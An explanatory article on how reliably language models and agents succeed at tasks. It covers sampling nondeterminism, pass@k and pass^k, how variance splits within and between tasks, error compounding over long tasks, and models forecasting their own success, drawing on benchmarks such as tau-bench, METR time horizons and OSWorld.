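# Reliability of language models as a probability of success: what it means for task length, repeated attempts and the value of progress

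## Success on a task as a probability

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it is given. Developers build agents by connecting a model's output to tools, such as a web browser or a company's order database, and running the model in a loop until the task ends. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt right or wrong. They usually report one number, the share of attempts that succeeded.

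The same language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even with the same instructions, so a probability describes its ability better than a yes or no. A model's success probability on a task is the chance that one attempt gives a correct result. Its success rate is the measured share of attempts that succeeded, on one task or averaged over many. The error rate is one minus the success rate.

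### Why the same task can end differently

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, with the likelier tokens weighted more heavily. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula: if token i has score yᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

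exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the top token. Each token drawn affects the scores for the tokens after it, so one early draw can change the rest of a long answer.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all chance from a model's answers, although in theory it should. Atil and colleagues ran five models of the GPT-4o generation ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with everything else fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs.

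Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), traced the variation at temperature zero to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, changes the order of the additions. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to an open model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also notes that the variation left at temperature zero occurs where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. When they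 replaced the arithmetic routines with ones unaffected by batch size, all thousand answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version of the new routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

Agents have a further source of chance because the world they act in varies. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Even when they ran three smaller open models at temperature zero with the kind of repeatable arithmetic He recommends, results still varied between runs. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 29.0% of single attempts but succeeded on all three attempts for only 20.5% of tasks. Another of the three, a Qwen model, succeeded on 29.3% of single attempts with these settings, down from 32.9% with random sampling. Repeatable computation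 can lower the success rate because the outcome it fixes may be a failure.

Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts from 61.2% to 55.7%. Wording had a larger effect. When the experimenters rewrote vague instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, an agent built on GPT-5 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% on the same measure. Some of what looks like chance comes from the agent guessing what the marking script checks for.

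### The coin toss

The simplest model of reliability treats each attempt at a task as one toss of a weighted coin that lands on success with probability p. The value of p applies to a particular combination of language model, task, temperature, tools, time limit and verifier, and may change if any of these changes. The verifier is whatever decides whether to accept an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person.

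Suppose the model makes k attempts at one task, each from a fresh start, so no attempt affects another. Three quantities follow.

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is p.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the chance of anything else.
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is p^k.

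The pass@k measure comes from code generation, where a program can test many candidate solutions and keep one that works. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and every attempt should succeed. In their benchmark, a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The attempt succeeds only if the shop's database ends in the right state and the customer has received the right information. The best agent they tested used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It succeeded in about 61% of retail attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

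For a benchmark, the experimenter must compute pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average over tasks. Putting the average success rate into the formula usually gives the wrong answer. If GPT-4o had had the same p of 0.61 on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so p must have varied across tasks.

### Two models that both score 50%

Two imaginary models attempt the same benchmark. Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, so its probability of success, p, is 1 on one half and 0 on the other. Model B has p = 0.5 on every task.

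| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 93.75% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 25% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6.25% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but anyone who had to use them would notice the difference within a day. Model A's user can learn which tasks it handles and delegate only those, while Model B's user can't rely on it for any task, since any attempt may fail without warning. If a trustworthy verifier is available and easy to run, however, B becomes much more useful than A. Making four attempts at each task and using the verifier to pick a correct one would solve nearly everything, while A gains nothing from trying again.

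A's developers can raise its score only by getting it to do tasks it has never done, while B's developers need it to succeed more often at tasks it already sometimes does. Either project could take the benchmark score from 50% to 90%, and a reader could not tell from the score which had happened. Real systems fall between A and B. The GPT-5 agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and in all ten attempts on about 36% (pass^10).

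### Points, odds and errors

The size of an improvement from 90% to 99% success depends on the scale used to measure it, and people who disagree about the pace of AI progress are sometimes using different scales.

Most headlines report improvements in percentage points. A second scale uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. A third scale uses only the error rate and measures an improvement by the factor by which it reduces failures.

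| Rise in success rate | Percentage points | Odds multiply by | Errors fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 9 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10% to 50% | 40 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 9 | 5 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 percentage points, more than four times the 9 points added by going from 90% to 99%. But the first improvement cuts the failure rate fivefold, while the second cuts it tenfold. The two are closer in size when measured by the odds of success, which rise ninefold in the first case and elevenfold in the second. Odds also treat both ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 10% is as large a step as going from 90% to 99%.

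The best scale for measuring progress depends on how the model is used. Percentage points suit someone who has a thousand separate tasks and loses a fixed amount on each failure. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% prevents 400 failures, and raising it from 90% to 99% prevents another 90. The error rate is more useful to someone who needs a long run without any failure. The same rise from 90% to 99% cuts the error rate to a tenth, which increases the average wait for the first failure from ten attempts to a hundred.

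Engineers measure reliability in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The formula is −log₁₀(error rate), so 50% is about 0.3 of a nine. The unit suits work where failures are rare and expensive. In *New Paper* (2026), a post about their research on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that autonomous work in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines. They also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If they are right, equal efforts would raise a 90% success rate by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09. They offer no measurements to support this expectation and say that time will tell.

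### What ten attempts can show

An experimenter estimates p by running the task n times, counting the successes c and calculating c/n. The typical error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.5 is 16 percentage points after ten attempts and 8 after forty. Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at least forty times on every retail task to get dependable success rates for single tasks. Most evaluations use far fewer runs. The average over a whole benchmark is much steadier than the rates for its separate tasks, because random errors across many tasks partly cancel out.

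Small samples affect estimates of pass^k the most. For c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate it as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to support such an exact figure. If p were 0.8, pass^8 would be 0.8^8, or 16.8%. By the usual 95% standard, eight successes in ten are compatible with any p from about 44% to about 97%, and over that range pass^8 goes from well under 1% to nearly 80%. The estimator is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but a single estimate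 from ten runs is very imprecise.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with error rate e has a probability of (1 − e)^n of making n attempts without a failure, and this stays above 5% until e reaches roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a little rough for small n (for ten attempts it gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%). A hundred attempts without a failure are therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 such attempts, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many attempts to demonstrate, regardless of how hard it was to achieve.

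### Capability and reliability

The coin-toss picture suggests that when models improve, a new model often succeeds nearly every time at tasks its predecessor could already do on a lucky attempt.

Parts of this view had appeared by 2024. In an August 2024 post, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan drew the distinction between capability and reliability on which the view depends. They wrote that a system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but cannot do it reliably. Their example was a travel agent that books the right destination nine times in ten, which would fail as a product. A month later, *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published papers, reported that an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 22% of the hardest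 tasks in one attempt and on 9% in each of three attempts. It cited the gains from repeated attempts as a reason to work on reliability, so that agents would consistently solve the problems they were capable of solving.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought that the techniques that reach 90% were unlikely to reach 100%, so closing that gap might require different methods. They also called it an open question whether anyone could build a deterministic system out of random components.

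In these statements, reliability means how high p is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover how steadily a system behaves and how predictably and harmfully it fails. One of the paper's twelve measures, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, with p estimated by the measured success rate. Model A scores a perfect 1 and model B scores 0, a difference that the average success rate doesn't show. But a model that fails every task every time also scores 1. And when a model's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, returning to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. Anyone claiming that reliability has or hasn't improved therefore needs to say which meaning they are using.

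Under either meaning, the view can apply only to tasks on which a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. That describes every task for model B and none for model A. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on about a third of software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours.

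## Whether chance lies in the attempt or in the task

Models A and B from the previous section both score 50%, but chance affects their results differently. Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, so chance determines only which task a user happens to bring. Model B has even odds on every task, so chance determines whether each attempt succeeds.

Repeating a task helps only to the extent that the model's result varies between attempts at that task. If the probability of success, p, differs between tasks, sorting them in advance can help, but only to the extent of that difference. A coin toss with a single value of p describes a whole benchmark only if every task has about the same p.

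Whether GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded depended partly on the task and partly on chance in each attempt, according to results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that METR predicted it would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

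"Every time" here means in a small number of attempts, since METR usually runs each task six times. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. Some tasks in the "always" and "never" groups therefore probably have uncertain outcomes that six runs didn't reveal, and the true share of uncertain tasks is more likely to be above a third than below it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each desktop task, and it had mixed results on about 42% of them.

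### Splitting the variance

A formula from basic statistics measures how much of the chance lies in each place. Score an attempt 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, pick a task at random, and make one attempt. If p̄ is the average success probability over all tasks, the variance of the score is p̄(1 − p̄), and it splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E means the average over tasks. E[p(1 − p)] is the variance within tasks, which arises because repeated attempts at the same task can end differently. Var(p) is the variance between tasks, which arises because some tasks have a higher p than others. The formula holds because E[p(1 − p)] equals p̄ − E[p²] and Var(p) equals E[p²] − p̄², so they sum to p̄ − p̄².

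Models A and B both have p̄ = 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25. All of this variance lies between tasks for model A and within tasks for model B. In a stylised version of METR's finding, a third of the tasks have p = 0, a third have p = 0.5 and a third have p = 1. The variance within tasks is then 0.25/3, or about 0.083, which is a third of the total.

| | Model A | Three equal groups | Model B |
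|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of variance within tasks | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| pass^8 | 50% | 33% | 0.4% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 67% | 99.6% |
| Chance of success after one success on the same task | 100% | 83% | 50% |

The three-group model's pass^8 is 33%, more than eighty times the 0.4% predicted by raising its average success rate to the eighth power. Nearly all of that 33% comes from the tasks it always solves. The mixed tasks contribute almost nothing, because the model rarely solves one eight times in a row.

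The mixed tasks in METR's data need not all have p = 0.5, and the result depends somewhat on how their probabilities are spread. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of variance within tasks would fall to 22% and pass^8 would rise to about 37%. If the benchmark is large, two attempts at every task are enough to estimate how the variance splits within and between tasks without assuming anything about the spread, because pass^2 equals p̄² + Var(p). For the three-group model, pass^2 is about 42%, and subtracting 0.5² leaves a variance between tasks of about 0.17.

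### Repeated runs in customer service

In the retail tests of Yao and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts on average, and its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. A task that an agent always solves counts in full towards pass^8, so GPT-4o can have always solved at most about 25% of the tasks. Those tasks supply at most about 25 of the 61 points in its average, so more than half of its successes came on tasks that it could also fail.

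Some of that chance came from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the customer worded the same request differently from run to run. Real customers vary too, and a shop would want its agent to cope with this.

Faults in a benchmark can distort the split, because no number of attempts will solve a task with a wrong answer key. Yao and colleagues examined the 40 failures in one pass through the 115 retail tasks and traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. In March 2026, Sierra, the customer-service software company whose researchers built τ-bench, released a new edition with further corrections from outside users.

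OpenAI used a similar measure when it launched o1 pro mode in December 2024. It counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in all four attempts, which is equivalent to pass^4.

Agents' scores on the original τ-bench domains have since risen a long way, and leading models now routinely score above 80% on a single attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 extension of the benchmark. The extension uses a harder setting, a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. An average task draws on about 19 of these and takes between nine and ten tool calls, and the agent may have to discover a procedure midway through the conversation.

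| Model on the banking tasks | One attempt | All four attempts | Fourth power of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, at launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

Both models succeeded four times in a row far more often than they would have if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, so much of the variation came from differences between tasks. Dividing pass^4 by the average success rate gives the probability that three more attempts succeed, given one success on a randomly chosen task. This probability rose from about 36% to about 55%. The average and pass^4 rose by nearly the same amount, 11.9 and 11.3 points, as they would if about a ninth of the tasks had moved from never succeeding to always succeeding. Other shifts would fit equally well, such as some tasks moving from "never" to "sometimes" while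 others moved from "sometimes" to "always". Sierra also changed the search tools and the reasoning effort between the two measurements, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the models.

A task's p depends on the setting as well as the model. In *τ-Voice*, a spoken-conversation version of the benchmark, GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio. These averages can't show whether the voice agents always fail some tasks that can be completed in text or just complete them less reliably. Finding out would take repeated runs in both settings.

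### How conversation makes outcomes less certain

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for written instructions in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of work, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and cut each into pieces. In one original, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the facts over several turns. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations in all.

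Average performance fell by 39% when the information came in pieces. To find out why, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which approximates the best case. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points.

An average gap of 50 points means that roughly half of the instructions had clearly mixed outcomes, not that a typical instruction varied by half. Four of the six kinds of work have only two scores, 0 for wrong and 100 for right. With ten runs, the gap for one of these instructions is 100 points if the model succeeded at least twice and failed at least twice, and otherwise close to zero. The estimate of half is rough because the other two kinds of work have graded scores. On this reading, the doubling of unreliability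 means that spreading the information over several turns moved many instructions from the "always" group to the "sometimes" group, and the smaller fall in aptitude means that relatively few moved to "never".

The new wording explains little of the drop. When Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces in a single list, performance averaged 95% of the original level. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to produce the effect. The models often proposed a full answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and built on that answer when the missing facts arrived. An early guess that happens to be right does no harm, which would explain why the same conversation sometimes ends well.

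Lowering the temperature helped much less in conversation than it did with complete instructions. For GPT-4o, setting it to zero cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the instruction was complete. In conversation, unreliability was still about 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Repeating the earlier facts at every turn raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 65% on four of the six kinds of work, compared with 93% for complete instructions.

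The experiment used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a way to make models steadier over several turns, still starts from these figures. Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because their conversations always ended with enough information to solve the task and real ones may not.

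### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Among the tasks that a model fails, it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these with another standard split:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model's bias is its tendency to settle on a particular wrong option, and its variance is how much its answers scatter among the options. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when all its errors are inconsistent.

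Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it is not a measure of unreliability and can rise as a model becomes more reliable. On a pass-fail test with a success probability of p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. If model B improved from 50% to 90% on every task, its error-incoherence would therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A second attempt would usually avoid the few errors it still made. Hägele and colleagues likewise point out that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence at the same time.

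The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, drawing at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark and repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified, where they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models did worse on the questions where they reasoned longest, and a lower p by itself lowers error-incoherence, so the pass-or-fail arithmetic alone would suggest a fall. The rise therefore reflects a real change in the kind of error, with errors more scattered and less often repeated on the questions that take longer.

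Difficulty could still have caused both the long reasoning and the scatter. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at their median length. The longer samples were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This does not establish that length causes inconsistency, because an attempt may go wrong first and then run long, and they did not test any mechanism.

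The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On easy questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, error-incoherence fell as the Qwen3 models grew. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias shrank faster than variance on those questions, so the larger models had fewer fixed wrong answers but still gave scattered ones. One would expect this pattern if larger models sometimes solve hard questions that smaller models never solve, and always solve easier questions that smaller models solve only sometimes.

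Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known right answer, and they warn that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards a badly specified goal. METR's finding is also a reason not to assume that inconsistent failure already dominates, because in the three-group version two thirds of all failures occur on tasks the model never solves. METR gives that breakdown for only one range of task lengths, so we can't tell whether the proportion changes as tasks get longer.

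### Telling in advance which tasks will fail

The split of the variance also limits how well anyone can forecast a model's success. A forecaster who knows only the average and predicts p̄ for every task has an average squared error of p̄(1 − p̄). One who knows the exact p of every task still has an average squared error of E[p(1 − p)]. Knowing the tasks can therefore reduce the error by at most the difference, Var(p). This difference is two thirds of the first forecaster's error for the three-group model and zero for model B, whose failures nobody could predict.

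Users have some rough guides to which tasks a model will fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks, but among METR's tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others. In Yao and colleagues' shop, requests that needed more changes to the database failed more often. A person's sense of difficulty may be less useful. Hägele and colleagues found that models did worse on the GPQA questions where they reasoned longest, but people's difficulty labels barely predicted how long a model would reason. The length of another model's reasoning predicted this better.

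The simplest way to test a model on a recurring task is to have it try the task. Under the three-group model, one success raises the chance of success on the next attempt from 50% to 83%, and one failure lowers it to 17%. Two successes raise it to 90%. Earlier attempts don't change the estimate for model B, which has the same p on every task.

The model itself might also forecast its success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates to the problems they went on to solve. The standard measure of this ability, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure,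 with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. For the three-group model, even a forecaster who knew every task's p would score only 0.94, because some successes and failures come from tasks with the same p.

More capable models did not reliably make better forecasts. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked problems better than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

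In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write code. A correct program earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and the model could decline. They drew half of the problems from a set that all the models had solved and half from a set that all had failed. This probably excluded most problems with uncertain outcomes, so nearly all the chance lay in the task, as it does for model A. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew in advance which problems it would solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

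The models received the results of their earlier contracts, but not all of them learned from those results. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and earned more as a result. It got no better at telling solvable problems from the others, but it became somewhat less overconfident, and because it was risk-averse, this was enough to make it decline many more contracts. The models' choices were roughly consistent with their own estimates, so overconfidence caused more of the losses than poor reasoning about risk did.

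Models often forecast their success no better after working on a task. In a third experiment, ten models worked through 499 software repairs and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models gave estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better after they submitted their answers than after the first step. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

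Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now superseded, and they had no human forecasts to compare with on these tasks. They cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which models forecast their own scores on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better.

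### Raising reliability by declining tasks

A model that can partly foresee its failures can raise its success rate without getting better at any task. The gain is easiest to calculate in odds:

odds on accepted tasks = odds on all tasks × (share accepted of those it would solve / share accepted of those it would fail)

Suppose a model could solve 50 of 100 contracts and, as in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. If it accepts 40 of the solvable contracts and 20 of the others, the ratio is 2 and its success rate on accepted contracts is 67%. With a stricter threshold, it might accept 25 of the solvable contracts and 5 of the others, which raises the ratio to 5 and the success rate to 83%. Both policies earn $20, although the stricter one accepts half as many contracts. If each failure cost $5 instead, the looser policy would lose $60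 and the stricter one would break even.

A model can reach very high reliability by declining tasks only if it predicts very well which ones it would fail. To get from 50% to 99%, it must be 99 times as likely to accept a task it would solve as one it would fail. If it accepts half of the tasks it would solve, it can accept only about one in 200 of those it would fail. Starting from 90%, the ratio need only be 11. The weak and overconfident forecasts that Barkan and colleagues measured are better suited to modest improvements than to reaching 99% or higher.

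Chance within tasks also limits how much can be gained by declining tasks. In the three-group model, a perfect forecaster could accept only the tasks with p = 1 and succeed every time, but it would decline two thirds of the work and give up a third of the successes it could have had. If it also accepted the tasks with p = 0.5, it would do twice as much work and succeed 75% of the time. For model B, declining tasks would reduce the work done but leave the success rate at 50%.

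## How small errors add up over long tasks

Most tasks people give an agent take many steps, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Booking a flight may involve a dozen searches, comparisons and forms, and a model that gets eleven of them right may still book the wrong flight. The probability that the whole task succeeds depends on how often the model gets each step right and on what happens after a mistake.

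The simplest way to calculate a model's chance of completing a long task assumes that every step has the same chance p of being correct (the model's step accuracy), that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and that mistakes are never corrected. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. This is the same calculation as pass^k, with steps in place of attempts.

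| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | almost 0 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 steps |

A step accuracy of 99% sounds excellent, but it gets a model through a hundred-step task only about one time in three.

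### LeCun's argument against long outputs

In March 2023, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta and New York University, used this formula to argue against language models at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Language models are autoregressive, meaning each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun pictured all possible token sequences as a tree in which only some branches are correct answers. If every token has a probability e of leaving the correct branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the slides for his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he called autoregressive models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

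Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that an answer would have even odds of being correct after about 70 tokens if e, the chance of error per token, were 1%, and after about 700 if e were 0.1%. Language models now write much longer programs that often work, so either e is far below 0.1% or one of the argument's assumptions is wrong.

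LeCun called the assumption of independence a strong one in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide from September 2025 that states the assumption beside the formula.

But his argument doesn't depend mainly on the errors being independent. Let eᵢ be the chance of leaving the correct branches at token i, given that the answer has stayed on them so far. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are independent. Leaving the correct branches is also final by definition. If a model writes something false and then corrects it, and the marker accepts the corrected answer, the answer never left the correct branches.

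The argument depends on eᵢ staying above some fixed level as the answer grows. If eᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i, the probability of success declines as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decline. If eᵢ falls fast enough that the sum of all the eᵢ is finite, the probability levels off above zero. That could happen when the early part of an answer determines most of what follows.

In posts after the debate (reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*), LeCun also argued that training could make e smaller but could never remove the problem. For a task of a given length, though, it is enough to make e sufficiently small. With e at one in a million, a 10,000-token answer would be correct 99% of the time. His formula limits how long an output can be at a given error rate, and that limit rises as the error rate falls.

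### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula in the other direction. They asked how long a task can be before success falls to some rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives the length H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, this gives the last column of the table. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles the length. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds more steps when p is already high. An increase from 90.0% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step, while one from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347 steps and doubles the length.

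If the 50% length doubles at regular intervals, step accuracy has to rise by less each time. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires an increase from 91.7% to 95.8%, or 4.1 points. Going from 16 to 32 takes 2.1 points, and from 512 to 1,024 about 0.07. Progress measured by step accuracy would seem to have nearly stopped, even though task length was still growing exponentially. Sinha and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of short questions create this illusion, and they point to METR's time horizons, which were then doubling about every seven months.

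The calculation shows that task length can keep doubling while per-step accuracy improves by less each time, but it doesn't explain why the doubling happens. Each doubling requires developers to halve the error rate again, so the error rate falls by the same proportion each time. The formula doesn't predict whether developers can keep halving it or how much computing power that would take. METR also measures tasks in human working time, so applying the result to its measurements assumes that an hour of work contains about as many steps in a long task as in a short one.

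### A task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues then tested how closely real models follow the formula. They were responding to Shojaee and colleagues, who had seen reasoning models fail once puzzles became long enough and concluded that the models' thinking was an illusion. Sinha and colleagues objected that the models had followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong, so a model might know what to do and still make a mistake while doing it.

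The experiment isolates slips by using a task simple enough for a child. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words is 57. The model is given the plan (which word to look up at each turn) and the knowledge (what each word is worth), so it only has to execute the steps.

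They ran open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, a hundred times each, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would not be expected until turn 69. Its step accuracy over those 15 turns averaged at most about 95.5%.

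Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. A single-step test would have shown almost no difference between them, because nearly all of them were close to perfect on the first step.

Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they did only one half of the step, either looking up numbers or adding two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

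### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate at turn 100 as at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues checked this by scoring each turn on whether the model had added the right amount to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This counted each mistake only once, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

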